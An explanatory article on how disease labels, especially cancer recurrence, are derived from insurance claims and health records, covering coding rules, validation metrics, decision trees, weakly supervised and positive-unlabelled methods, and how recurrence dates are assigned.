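# Disease labels from insurance claims: how they are made, how they are tested, and what unvalidated labels do to research and medical AI

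## What is an insurance claim, and how does it become a disease label?

An administrative claim is a bill that a doctor, hospital or pharmacy sends to a health insurer or to a public payer such as Medicare, the US federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It lists dates and standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and for the procedures or drugs. Payers hold claims for very large populations over many years, which makes claims attractive for studying disease. But claims are requests for payment, so researchers have to infer from the pattern of codes who had a heart attack or whose cancer came back.

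A labelling algorithm makes that inference. It is a written rule or a learned model that turns one patient's coded records into a label, which states that a disease event did or did not happen, sometimes with a date. Drug studies, disease statistics and the training of medical AI then use the labels as if they were facts. How safe that is depends on how often the labels match patients' real conditions, and mismatches begin well before any algorithm runs, when a clinic writes its bill.

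### From a clinic visit to a row of data

Doreen Pike, an invented patient, is 71 and finished treatment for breast cancer in 2023. She has traditional "fee-for-service" Medicare, in which the government pays for each service. On 3 March 2026 she sees her oncologist about back pain. The oncologist suspects that the cancer has spread to her spine, writes "probable bone metastasis" in the notes and orders a scan.

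The practice's billing staff then fill in a claim. *Essential Claim Fields*, a training page from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lists the main entries: the diagnoses in order of priority, the date of each service, a code for the place, and a code for each procedure or supply. The form has room for 12 diagnosis codes, and CMS uses letter pointers to link them to the services. The diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Medicare claims switched to it from the ninth revision on 1 October 2015, so a patient history that spans that date can contain codes from both.

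A contractor processes the claim for Medicare, and the practice may have to correct and resubmit it. Researchers normally receive only the settled version, the "final action" claim, as CCW (2017) explains in its guide to the Chronic Conditions Data Warehouse, the store that supplies Medicare research files. The warehouse gives each person an identifier, which lets a researcher gather one patient's bills from different doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. Suppose that Doreen's scan is suspicious but inconclusive, that a biopsy then confirms the metastasis, and that she starts chemotherapy in April. Three of her rows might look like this:

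| Patient | Date | Diagnosis codes | Service code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7Q41 | 3 March 2026 | M54.50 (low back pain); Z85.3 (history of breast cancer) | 99214 (office visit) |
| 7Q41 | 10 March 2026 | M54.50; Z85.3 | 78306 (whole-body bone scan) |
| 7Q41 | 7 April 2026 | Z51.11 (visit for chemotherapy); C79.51 (secondary cancer of bone) | 96413 (chemotherapy infusion) |

The table does not include the oncologist's suspicion. The first two rows could equally belong to a breast cancer survivor with a strained back, and only the third points to a recurrence.

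The rows also don't contain the scan image, the biopsy report or the clinical notes. Medicare claims lack blood pressure readings, the results of common tests, and the stage and tissue type of a cancer, according to ResDAC's *Strengths and Limitations of CMS Administrative Data in Research* (2021), a guide from a centre that helps researchers use Medicare files. Australian administrative data have a similar gap. *Estimated incidence of disruptions to event-free survival from non-metastatic cancers*, a study of linked registry and treatment data in New South Wales, describes the absence of pathology and radiology results as a central limitation of using administrative data to infer recurrence.

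Each pharmacy record describes a single filled prescription. It gives a code for the drug and the quantity but no diagnosis, so when a drug has several uses, researchers have to guess why it was prescribed. Drugs that a clinic infuses, including much chemotherapy, mostly appear in the medical claims instead, so a researcher who searched only the pharmacy records would miss Doreen's treatment.

### Why the code and the disease come apart

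The coding rules cause some of the mismatch. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), in force since October 2026, set different rules for uncertain diagnoses in outpatients and hospital inpatients. For an outpatient, coders must not code a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable", "suspected" or "rule out". They code the symptom instead, which is why Doreen's first bill lists back pain. For a hospital inpatient, they code the condition "as if it existed". If Doreen's doctors had admitted her on 3 March and discharged her with "probable bone metastasis", her record would contain C79.51 before anyone had taken a biopsy. If the biopsy then turned out benign, the hospital would have little reason to reopen a paid bill. Coders may use the codes for Zika and COVID-19 only for confirmed cases, even in hospital.

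Clinics do not always follow the outpatient rule against coding a suspected disease as if it were confirmed. A clinic may put the suspected disease on the bill for a scan to explain why it ordered the scan. This "rule-out" code looks exactly like the code for a patient who has the disease, which is one reason to distrust a single outpatient code. ResDAC's *How to Pick the Best Algorithm* (2024) notes that many algorithms count a patient as a case after one inpatient claim or two outpatient claims. This convention is a little at odds with the coding rules, because it accepts a single inpatient code even though the rules allow that code to stand for a suspected disease.

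A field is also more reliable if it affects payment, according to ResDAC's rule of thumb. Obesity codes seldom affect payment, so many obese patients have none, while patients who undergo a procedure that Medicare covers only with an obesity code will reliably have one. Comparisons between the two groups would therefore partly reflect billing rules.

Payment can also increase the number of codes. Medicare pays private insurers to cover people who choose a "Medicare Advantage" plan, and it pays more for enrollees whose diagnoses predict higher costs. As a result, Medicare Advantage enrollees tend to get more diagnosis codes than they would in fee-for-service Medicare. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, calls this "coding intensity." Its explanations include fraudulent diagnoses, but also more complete recording by the plans, so an extra code may be a real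 diagnosis that a fee-for-service doctor would have left out.

The size of the effect is disputed. Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (2026) reports MedPAC's estimate that payments to the plans will exceed fee-for-service costs by 14%, or $76 billion, in 2026. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memorandum for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites a CMS analysis that puts coding intensity at only 1.5–2%. The disagreement is smaller than the gap between these figures, because the 14% also includes favourable selection, meaning that the plans attract people who cost less than their diagnoses predict. For labelling, the direction of the effect matters more than its size, because an algorithm that counts diagnosis codes can label more people as ill in one kind of plan than in another when their health is the same.

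Some care never reaches the file. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage covered 35.5 million people in February 2026, 55% of those eligible. The standard fee-for-service files omit most of their care, though separate "encounter" files now cover some of it. If Doreen moved to such a plan in May, her fee-for-service record would show almost no care from then on, and a careless analyst would mistake the gap for remission. Enrolment files list her months of coverage, so the mistake is avoidable. Other gaps are harder to detect. *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that submit such studies, lists cheap generic drugs that patients buy without insurance, free samples from doctors, and treatment for sexually transmitted infections, substance abuse or mental illness that patients pay for themselves.

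A disease has no code in the claims until a clinician recognises it, which may happen late or never. ResDAC names high blood pressure, depression and diabetes as conditions that often go undiagnosed. The FDA expects data from routine care to capture sudden, distinct events such as strokes and heart attacks better than the worsening of an existing illness, which may not lead to a new diagnosis code.

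Nearly all of these problems affect cancer recurrence. A tumour that returns in the same breast typically gets the same breast cancer code as the first tumour. Metastases have their own codes, but these can also be ambiguous. *Economic Burden of Recurrence Among Resected Medicare Patients With Early Stage NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer, excluded the code for secondary lung cancer from its definition of recurrence because the code might refer to the original cancer, a recurrence or a new primary tumour. ResDAC observes that the only sign of a recurrence is often the start of a new treatment. If the patient declines treatment, the claims may not show the recurrence at all.

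### Health records, registries and the cost of reading charts

Two other kinds of data could fill some of these gaps. An electronic health record is the file that clinicians keep to care for a patient. It contains the notes, test results and imaging reports that a claim lacks, though much of this is free text that a computer cannot simply count. It also covers only care given within the hospital system that keeps it, whereas an insurer receives bills from every provider it pays. FDA points out that claims are usually the more accurate source for prescription drugs taken at home, because they show that a pharmacy dispensed the drug, not just that a doctor prescribed it. For drugs given in a clinic, the health record may be more complete.

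Unlike both, a disease registry exists to count cases. Its staff collect a fixed set of facts about every patient with the disease in a given area. Cancer registries are among the best, but most record little about the disease after the first treatment. SEER, the main US programme, records the first diagnosis, the first course of treatment and, through linkage to death records, the date and cause of death. It does not collect recurrence, and *Incorporating Breast Cancer Recurrence Events Into Population-Based Cancer Registries Using Medical Claims* gives this as the reason researchers turned to claims. Germany is a partial exception. According to *Risk of loco-regional recurrence and distant metastases*, a German registry study, most federal states have extended their registries, and the common dataset now includes recurrence.

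When no registry has the answer, the patient's chart usually does, but reading every chart takes too long. At an illustrative half hour per chart, reviewing a million patients would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. *Identifying Breast Cancer Recurrence in Administrative Data*, a study from Ontario, calls manual review the gold standard for recurrence but not feasible for a whole population. Large reviews also need several readers, which can introduce error and bias, as *Evaluation of algorithms using administrative health and structured electronic medical record data* warns from experience in Manitoba. Privacy rules may also prevent researchers from seeing the charts at all. So researchers usually read a few hundred charts, use them to build or check an algorithm, and then use the algorithm to label everyone else.

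### What labels are for, and how to score them

Researchers can use labels to choose a study's patients, to define an exposure (the treatment or condition whose effect they are studying) or to define the outcome. For example, to study whether a drug prevents breast cancer from returning, they might use one algorithm to identify women with early breast cancer, a second to identify those who started the drug, and a third to identify those whose cancer returned. The second might use FDA's example definition of new use, which requires at least one pharmacy claim for the drug and none in the 365 days before it. An error at any step can change the study's result.

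To measure the errors, researchers compare the labels with a reference standard, the better source, most often a review of charts. The reference standard can itself be wrong. The comparison yields a two-by-two table of counts. Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of case-finding algorithms for recurrence of breast cancer*, worked with provincial administrative data from Alberta, Canada, on 598 patients, of whom 121 had a recurrence by chart review. The percentages they published for one of their algorithms correspond to these counts:

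| | Chart: recurrence | Chart: no recurrence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: recurrence | *a* = 114 (true positives) | *b* = 30 (false positives) | 144 |
| Label: no recurrence | *c* = 7 (false negatives) | *d* = 447 (true negatives) | 454 |
| Total | 121 | 477 | 598 |

Four measures come out of the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the algorithm labels as cases: *a*/(*a*+*c*) = 114/121 = 94.2%.
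- Specificity, the share of true non-cases that it labels as non-cases: *d*/(*b*+*d*) = 447/477 = 93.7%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients labelled as cases who are true cases: *a*/(*a*+*b*) = 114/144 = 79.2%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients labelled as non-cases who are true non-cases: *d*/(*c*+*d*) = 447/454 = 98.5%.

Xu and colleagues' algorithm had sensitivity and specificity both near 94%, but about one in five of the patients it labelled with a recurrence had not had one. Patients without a recurrence outnumbered those with one by almost four to one, so even a small error rate in the larger group produced 30 false positives. PPV would be lower still where recurrence is rarer. Their stricter version cut the false positives to 8 and raised PPV to 91.9%, but it missed 30 recurrences instead of 7.

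Which version is better depends on the use. In *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024) recommend high PPV for choosing a study's patients, high NPV for excluding people, high sensitivity for defining an exposure, and high specificity for defining an outcome. However, in the same group's survey of observational research on routine health data, only 26.6% of studies used a validated algorithm.

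Diagnosis codes used on their own vary widely in how well they agree with a better source. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 validation studies across nearly all branches of medicine. In the middle half of the results, sensitivity ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%, PPV from 59.4% to 91.1%, and specificity from 90.0% to 99.6%. Codes therefore miss a disease in people who have it far more often than they wrongly assign it to people who don't. Only 50 of the studies tested insurance claims, while 146 tested hospital records, so these ranges are only a rough guide to claims. The review also excluded algorithms that combine codes for different conditions or use information beyond diagnosis codes, which rules out most recurrence algorithms because they rely heavily on treatment information.

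## How are labelling algorithms built, from hand-written rules to learned models?

The simplest labelling algorithm counts a patient as a case if a particular diagnosis code appears anywhere in the record. Doreen's claim of 7 April, with its code for secondary cancer of bone, would be enough. A missing or misleading code can therefore directly cause a wrong label. More elaborate methods try to reduce missed cases without adding too many false ones, or the reverse. A clinician writes the conditions for some of these methods, while a computer chooses them for others using patients whose charts someone has read. Several newer methods try to use few charts or none.

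### Rules written by hand

Experts usually tighten a single-code rule by adding conditions. The counts in this table are invented, for 1,000 women who have had breast cancer treatment, 100 of whom have a recurrence:

| Rule | True cases labelled | Non-cases labelled | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metastasis code | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Two codes, at least 30 days apart, within a year | 80 | 30 | 80% | 73% |
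| The same, plus a new course of cancer treatment | 65 | 10 | 65% | 87% |
| The same, plus a year without treatment beforehand | 58 | 5 | 58% | 92% |

Requiring a second code removes many "rule-out" codes, because a woman whose scan comes back clear rarely gets the code again. It also misses women who die or change insurer before a second bill arrives. Requiring treatment removes women whose clinics kept recording a mistaken diagnosis, but it misses those who decline treatment. The last condition is a disease-free look-back period, meaning that the record shows no cancer treatment for some time before the event. This removes women who are still on their first course of treatment, but it misses early recurrences. Hormone tablets have to be exempt, because many women take them for years after successful surgery.

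Adding a condition with "and" can only remove patients from the labelled group, so sensitivity cannot rise. PPV rises if the condition removes a larger share of the false positives than of the true positives. Adding a condition with "or" can only bring patients into the group, so sensitivity cannot fall, though PPV usually drops.

*Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records*, a 2025 study of cancer progression, reports that earlier claims algorithms with a sensitivity above 90% had a PPV of only about 50% or lower. One cause is that doctors also change treatment for reasons other than a worsening cancer. Codes from the original tumour can also be mistaken for a recurrence. To address this, *A population-based estimation of breast cancer recurrence in northeast Italy* set a different treatment-free period for each tumour subtype, because the first course of treatment lasts longer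 for some subtypes. The Italian team could not review charts, so nobody knows how many errors this removed.

A rule's accuracy also depends on whether the event leaves distinctive records. A 2025 review of prostate cancer algorithms, *Diagnostic Performance of Prostate Cancer Disease‐Specific Phenotypes Identified Using Real‐World Databases*, judged those based on claims and laboratory values unsuitable for finding distant metastasis because their PPV was very low. Yet a French claims algorithm for metastatic cancer that no longer responds to hormone treatment agreed well with chart review, probably because that stage has characteristic drugs. Relapse of acute leukaemia also leaves distinctive records, and Xu and colleagues cite a rule for it, using US registry and Medicare data, that reached 86% sensitivity and 95% PPV, though in only 89 patients.

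Two reasonable rules can produce very different disease rates from the same records. Vogel and Cordier (2025), in *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data*, counted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in more than 2.6 million Swiss hospital stays. The rate was 2.40% using codes that name sepsis, but 6.58% using a common alternative that accepts any infection code combined with a code for organ failure. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* (2026) compares three definitions of breast cancer in one network of health records. It treats the choice of codes, repeats, treatment evidence and look-back period as something that can change a study's results, and does not try to determine which definition is correct.

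### Decision trees: the Alberta algorithms

The author of a rule has to guess which conditions matter and where to set the cut-offs. A decision tree takes both from patients whose true status is known. Xu and colleagues built theirs from Alberta's physician billing claims, hospital and emergency records, cancer registry and treatment dates. They gave the computer these indicators:

- a new round of chemotherapy, meaning more than two administrations, some time after the primary treatment
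- a second biopsy, mammogram, mastectomy or course of radiotherapy
- a second cluster of visits to oncologists after a long gap
- age, tumour stage, type of surgery and death from cancer.

Xu and colleagues tried gaps of 180, 365 and 540 days for the indicators that depend on timing, and 365 worked best. They did not include metastasis codes, which American algorithms rely on, because Canadian administrative data contain few of them and because they expected treatment patterns to transfer to other data systems more easily than codes would.

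The tree-growing program searches for the indicator that best separates patients with a recurrence from those without. It measures how mixed a group is with the Gini index. If a share *p* of the group had a recurrence, the index is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the patients have the same outcome and 0.5 when the group is evenly split. In the whole Alberta cohort, *p* was 121/598, which gives an index of 0.32. The best first split was new chemotherapy at least a year after primary treatment. About 70 of the 79 women who had it (89%) had a recurrence, compared with about 51 of the other 519. The two groups have indices of 0.20 and 0.18, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.18, over 40% lower than the index for the whole cohort.

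The program then repeats the search within each group. In the high-sensitivity version, the sequence ran as follows:

| Among patients not yet labelled | Newly labelled as recurrence | Of these, true recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| New chemotherapy after a year or more | 79 | about 70 |
| New radiotherapy after a year or more | 32 | 23 |
| Death from cancer | 24 | 18 |
| Mastectomy after the primary treatment | 9 | about 3 |

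The last figure is not in the study but follows from the published totals. Because this tree is a chain of "or" conditions, each step finds more of the recurrences, but the final step adds about twice as many false positives as true ones. Death from cancer is a useful indicator because it can catch women who had no treatment for their recurrence. But the team obtained it by linking death records, and a researcher with only claims might not have it. Doreen would pass the first split on her third infusion.

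A tree that keeps splitting will eventually fit noise in its tuning data, so the team stopped splitting when a group fell below ten patients. They then chose the smallest candidate tree whose error rate was within one standard error of the lowest. They also pruned by hand, for example removing age because it complicated the tree and contributed little.

Different versions came from changing the penalties. If the program treats a missed recurrence as a costlier mistake than a false alarm, it prefers splits that label more women. Xu and colleagues published five versions, of which the first and last in this table are the two already compared:

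| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 94.2% | 93.7% | 79.2% | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Balanced specificity and NPV | 91.7% | 94.5% | 81.0% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| Balanced sensitivity and PPV | 89.3% | 96.2% | 85.7% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| High accuracy | 85.1% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| High PPV | 75.2% | 98.3% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

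They recommend the high-sensitivity version for a first sweep that later checks will narrow down, the high-PPV version for recruiting people who have certainly had a recurrence, and the version that balances sensitivity and PPV for estimating how common recurrence is. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients labelled correctly, is nearly useless for choosing among them. It varies by barely one percentage point while sensitivity varies by 19, and an algorithm that labelled nobody as having a recurrence would still be 80% accurate. The team preferred to combine two of the five algorithms and review charts wherever the two disagreed.

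These figures cover the whole cohort, including the 60% of patients whose data were used to build the trees. The cohort was also unusual because it was made up of women aged 40 or under and women who had chemotherapy before surgery, both groups at high risk of recurrence. This helps explain why the high-sensitivity tree had a PPV above 50% when other sensitive claims algorithms have had PPVs of 50% or less.

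### Classifying each treatment: the Leeds ovarian cancer study

The Alberta trees classify each patient once. For a cancer that returns repeatedly, researchers may prefer to classify each treatment as starting a new episode or continuing an old one. Coles, McInerney and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluation of machine learning methods for the retrospective detection of ovarian cancer*, for 531 patients at a hospital trust in Leeds, England. They used hospital chemotherapy records, not insurance claims, covering 6,619 treatments between 2008 and 2021. Chart reviewers had recorded which episode of the disease each treatment was for. About 9% of the treatments opened a new episode because the cancer had either returned or progressed, and the researchers did not distinguish between the two.

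Preparing the records took clinical judgement. The hospital system listed 127 drug regimens, including some that appeared twice under different spellings, and an experienced oncologist sorted them into 26 groups. The team then described each treatment by seven candidate features: the days since diagnosis, the drug group, the gap in days since the previous treatment, and the drug group and gap of the treatments just before and just after. They included the gap to help distinguish a relapse from a change of drug because of side effects, since a relapse usually follows a longer pause.

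The team randomly split the data by patient rather than by treatment, with 354 patients for training and 177 for testing, because two treatments of one patient resemble each other and a model trained on one could classify the other more easily. They compared four kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each feature and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree works as in the Alberta example, and a conditional inference tree differs mainly in using statistical tests to choose its splits. A random forest grows many trees on random portions of the data and takes their majority vote.

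Every possible combination of the seven features went through repeated cross-validation, which means training on nine-tenths of the training patients and checking on the rest, in rotation. All four models did best with the same three features: the current drug group, the previous drug group and the gap between the two treatments. The team ranked the models by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, which is high only when both are high. On the test patients they found:

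| Model | F1, treatments | Sensitivity, treatments | PPV, treatments | F1, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.941 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.966 |
| Conditional inference tree | 0.878 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 0.941 |
| Decision tree | 0.860 | 87.2% | 84.7% | 0.943 |
| Logistic regression | 0.849 | 76.7% | 95.0% | 0.952 |

Logistic regression missed almost a quarter of the new episodes, probably because the meaning of a gap of some months depends on which drug follows it, and a simple sum of contributions represents such combinations badly. But logistic regression ranks second in the last column, where a patient counts as recurrent if the model flags any of her treatments. Finding one of a patient's several relapses is enough to label her correctly. The more complex model is therefore much easier to justify if a study needs every relapse and its date than if it only needs to know who relapsed.

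Simple methods are competitive at that easier task. Coles and colleagues compare their forest's 98.8% sensitivity for patients with 97.3% for a hand-written Danish rule and 96% for an American decision tree, both for breast cancer. The forest's PPV of 94.4% is high partly because about half of the Leeds patients had a relapse. If only 20% had relapsed, as in Alberta, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 82%. The method can find only relapses that doctors treated with drugs, and the team expected to retrain it as prescribing habits changed. They thought the plain decision tree was the better choice for hospital staff, who could read its eight splitting rules and write them into an ordinary database query.

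### Silver labels

The Alberta and Leeds methods both depended on people who had read hundreds of charts. Weakly supervised methods avoid most of that work by training on "silver" labels, which are less reliable than the "gold" labels from chart review. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (2026) describes silver labels as proxies for the outcome that researchers can take directly from the data, without expert review. PheNorm, a widely used method from 2018, started with three: the number of times the diagnosis code appears, the number of times the clinical notes mention the disease, and the sum of the two. It adjusts these counts for how much care a patient uses, because patients who visit more often collect more codes of every kind. It then models the adjusted counts as a mix of two overlapping groups, one with the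 disease and one without, and estimates each patient's probability of having the disease.

Researchers can then use their few reviewed charts for testing. *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing*, a 2026 study of severe allergic reactions, did so with both claims and health records. One of its four silver labels counted the visits that carried an anaphylaxis code, and another counted words beginning with "anaph" in the notes. A researcher who has only claims has no notes to search, which leaves the code count and yes/no facts such as whether the patient ever received a certain drug. The original PheNorm software was not designed for yes/no facts, a gap that *Using binary silver labels in electronic health records-based computable phenotyping algorithms* (2026) tries to fill.

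The method needs the silver label's errors to be unrelated to the other features in the model. Suppose that ten clinics each follow 100 breast cancer survivors, that ten women at each clinic have a recurrence, and that the silver label is two or more metastasis codes. At nine clinics the label is perfect. The tenth puts a metastasis code on the bill for every follow-up scan, so 40 of its women without a recurrence also get the label. A model trained on these labels will estimate the risk of recurrence at 50% for the tenth clinic and 10% for the others, when the true risk is 10% at all of them. Adding a million more patients with the same pattern of errors would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. If the 40 errors had been spread evenly, four to a clinic, the model would have estimated the same risk at every clinic, and the errors would not have changed its ranking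 of patients.

Without charts, a team may not notice that this has happened. Liu, Wang and Hong (2024), in *A Semiparametric Approach for Robust and Efficient Learning with Biobank Data*, warn that such methods can be inaccurate when the proxies are weak, and that the methods do not give a reliable estimate of their own performance. Some newer models are designed to correct the labels during training. *A Weakly Supervised Transformer for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Subphenotyping from EHRs* (2025) keeps confirmed labels fixed and replaces the silver labels with the model's own predictions after each round of training. This should help with scattered errors, but it could equally reinforce a billing habit that the model has already learned to treat as a sign of disease, unless the confirmed cases contradict it.

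### Anchor variables

An anchor is a recorded fact that appears only in people who have the disease, although many who have it lack the fact. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping with Internally Assessable Performance (PhIAP)*, set out two requirements. The anchor must have a perfect PPV. And its sensitivity, *c*, must be the same for all patients with the disease, whatever the rest of their record looks like. If both hold, then for any record *x*:

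*p*(anchor | *x*) = *c* × *p*(disease | *x*)

An ordinary model can estimate the left-hand side, because the data record who has the anchor. Dividing that estimate by *c* gives the chance of disease, without any confirmed non-cases. Dividing the overall share of patients with the anchor by *c* gives the prevalence.

The second requirement is more likely to fail. For recurrence, a natural anchor would be a drug that doctors give only for metastatic cancer. Suppose there are 500 younger and 500 older survivors, with 50 recurrences in each group, and that 40 of the younger women with a recurrence receive the drug but only 10 of the older women do, because frail patients often go without it. Half of the 100 recurrences are treated with the drug, so *c* is 0.5. The drug appears in 8% of all the younger women and 2% of the older, and dividing by *c* gives estimated risks of 16% and 4%, when both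 are really 10%. The total number of recurrences is correct, but younger women appear four times as likely to have one, so a study of age and recurrence would report a difference that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on hospital records for primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure. Their anchor was a specialised test or operation that in practice follows a firm diagnosis, and at first 101 of 3,579 patients had it. A model that used only demographic data, blood pressure and time in the health system estimated that 30% of the patients had the disease. Adding laboratory results, diagnosis codes and terms from the notes lowered the estimate to 7–8%. The anchored patients were the same throughout, so their estimated share of all true cases rose from about a tenth to more than a third only because the model changed. An internal check of predicted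 against expected case numbers did flag the first model as poor.

Clinicians who read the charts confirmed the disease in 77–80% of the patients to whom the final models gave a probability above 50%. A simple rule based on two diagnosis codes had a slightly higher confirmation rate, 85%, but the models found seven more patients whom neither that rule nor a laboratory rule had found.

*Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models* (Halpern, Horng and Sontag, 2016) allows an anchor to be wrong in some patients, provided that its error rates are known. Finding those rates usually requires someone to read charts. The paper models 23 conditions at once in emergency department records. As the model fitted the records better, its predictions of the conditions got worse, because the categories meant to represent diseases drifted towards other patterns in the data. Adding a term to the training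 objective that rewarded the model for predicting the anchors prevented this drift.

Vauvelle, Tomlinson and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotyping with Positive Unlabelled Learning for Genome-Wide Association Studies*, used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read the sequence of general-practice and hospital codes in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. It predicted the heart attack code better than logistic regression did, with an average precision of 0.67 against 0.55. Because that score measures how well a model predicts who has the code, a model could improve it by learning more about coding patterns without getting better at identifying heart attacks, so the team also checked whether its labels recovered known genetic associations.

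### Learning from positive and unlabelled patients

Anchor methods are a form of positive-unlabelled learning, which treats patients with a diagnosis code as cases and everyone else as unknown. This suits claims data because a missing code is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease. Most of these methods assume that the coded cases are a random sample of all cases. Kumar and Lambert (2024) point out in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* that this assumption often fails in medicine because doctors are more likely to diagnose severe disease.

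A method that assumes doctors code cases at random can miss most of the uncoded ones. Suppose that 400 people in an insurance plan have opioid use disorder, 100 severely and 300 mildly, and that doctors have coded 80 of the severe cases but only 15 of the mild ones. About 84% of the coded cases are severe, so the method assumes that 84% of the uncoded cases are too. Because only 20 severe cases are uncoded, it would estimate about 24 uncoded cases in total (20 divided by 0.84), when there are 305.

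Kumar and Lambert's method, PULSNAR, groups similar coded patients into clusters and makes a separate estimate for each cluster. With one cluster of severe cases and one of mild cases, it could in principle recover all 305. But it still assumes that coding is random within each cluster, and if a whole type of patient never gets the code, it has no coded patients from which to form a cluster for that type.

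*Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Kumar, Moomtaheen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the claims of 3.34 million commercially insured Americans who had filled an opioid prescription. Of these patients, 1.35% had a code for opioid use disorder. The method estimated that 5.08% had the disorder, which would mean that almost three in four people with it had no code. Some of the added cases look plausible, because the model assigned the disorder to 38% of uncoded patients with a record of buprenorphine, a drug that treats it, and to about 3% of other uncoded patients.

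The team could not check any of them, because they had no clinical notes. They cite other studies' estimates of 2–5% as reassurance, but their own figure is at the very top of that range. The design is also worrying, because Kumar and colleagues used only the history before the first code for coded patients, but the whole record for uncoded patients. Covid vaccination was then one of the strongest signs of not having the disorder. The team suggest that this is because the pandemic reduced access to addiction care. A simpler explanation is that a patient first coded in 2018 could not have had a vaccination in the part of the record given to the model. If so, the model was partly separating short histories from long ones, and it is hard to tell whether that raised or lowered the estimate.

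The choice of method can matter even more than the choice of data. Vogel and Cordier ran three positive-unlabelled methods on their Swiss hospital records, mainly using the costs of each stay, reasoning that hospitals treat sepsis even when nobody codes it. Two of the methods hide some known cases, called "spies", among the unlabelled patients and treat anyone who scores lower than every spy as a reliable non-case. With a simple classifier, this raised the sepsis rate from 2.4% to about 83%. With a stronger one, the rate was between 17% and 61%, depending on the cut-off. The third method, which repeatedly drops patients whose current status looks doubtful and retrains on the rest, gave rates between 4.3% and 17.2%.

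All three methods recovered most of the known cases, so sensitivity alone could not identify the absurd results. Vogel and Cordier ruled those out using earlier chart reviews, which had found 2.4 to 4.1 times as much sepsis as the codes showed. Only the third method produced estimates in that range, and only at some cut-offs. The study therefore shows that such a method can be made to agree with chart review, but not that it could replace chart review.

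Checking individual patients is more informative. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) applied PULSNAR to the health records of 1.33 million US veterans. Codes showed self-harm in 1.85% of them, while the method estimated 10.46%. Reviewers then read the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, one from each percentage point of predicted probability between 1% and 97%. They would have found about 48 cases if the probabilities had been accurate, but they found 39. Rescaling the predictions to match the chart review lowered the overall estimate by about a quarter, to 7.91%. By that estimate, the codes missed roughly three-quarters of the self-harm that clinicians had written down.

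## How do these methods put a date on an event?

Most of the algorithms described so far show only whether an event happened. To study how long patients stay free of cancer, researchers also need to know when it came back. Recurrence-free survival is the time from surgery to recurrence, so a recurrence date that is six months late makes the survival time six months too long. Studies of what happens after a recurrence also start counting from the recurrence date, which they call the index date.

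Dating an event is harder than detecting it, and some teams don't try. Researchers in Manitoba left timing out of their definition of recurrence because including it "would only lead to poorer results" (*Evaluation of algorithms using administrative health and structured electronic medical record data*).

### Which date counts?

A single recurrence has several possible dates. For Doreen Pike, the invented patient whose breast cancer spread to her spine, they might be these:

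| What happened | Date | Where a researcher could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The tumour began to grow in the bone | Unknown, probably 2025 or earlier | Nowhere |
| Her oncologist first suspected it | 3 March 2026 | Clinical notes |
| A biopsy confirmed it | 24 March 2026 | Pathology report |
| A bill first carried a metastasis code | 24 March or 7 April 2026 | Claims |
| Chemotherapy began | 7 April 2026 | Claims |
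| She had her third infusion | 19 May 2026 | Claims |

The metastasis code appears on the earlier date only if the biopsy bill includes the result. Doreen would meet the Alberta trees' chemotherapy condition at her third infusion, 11 weeks after her oncologist's first suspicion, although a researcher could backdate the event to the first infusion.

The biological onset is much earlier, as blood tests for fragments of tumour DNA suggest. *Monitoring of circulating tumor DNA allows early detection of disease relapse* followed 70 patients with operable breast cancer, 35 of whom relapsed. In 17 of those 35, the test detected tumour DNA a median of 10.3 months before doctors found the relapse. The samples were taken 6 to 12 months apart, so the DNA may have been present even earlier. *Is Radiographic Aftercare Obsolete?* describes one patient with a gap of four years and nine months. Claims algorithms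 cannot recover these dates, because there are no bills for a tumour until someone notices it.

Even the dates that clinicians could observe need definitions. *The Aarhus statement*, which sets standards for research on early cancer diagnosis, defines the first presentation as the earliest point at which a clinician could have started investigating, given the patient's symptoms and history. If Doreen had mentioned her back to another doctor in January, that visit might count as the first presentation, even if the doctor did not suspect cancer. *Diagnostic routes and time intervals for patients with colorectal cancer* adapts the statement to define five dates: first symptom, first presentation, referral, diagnosis and start of treatment. Of these, claims usually show the start of treatment best.

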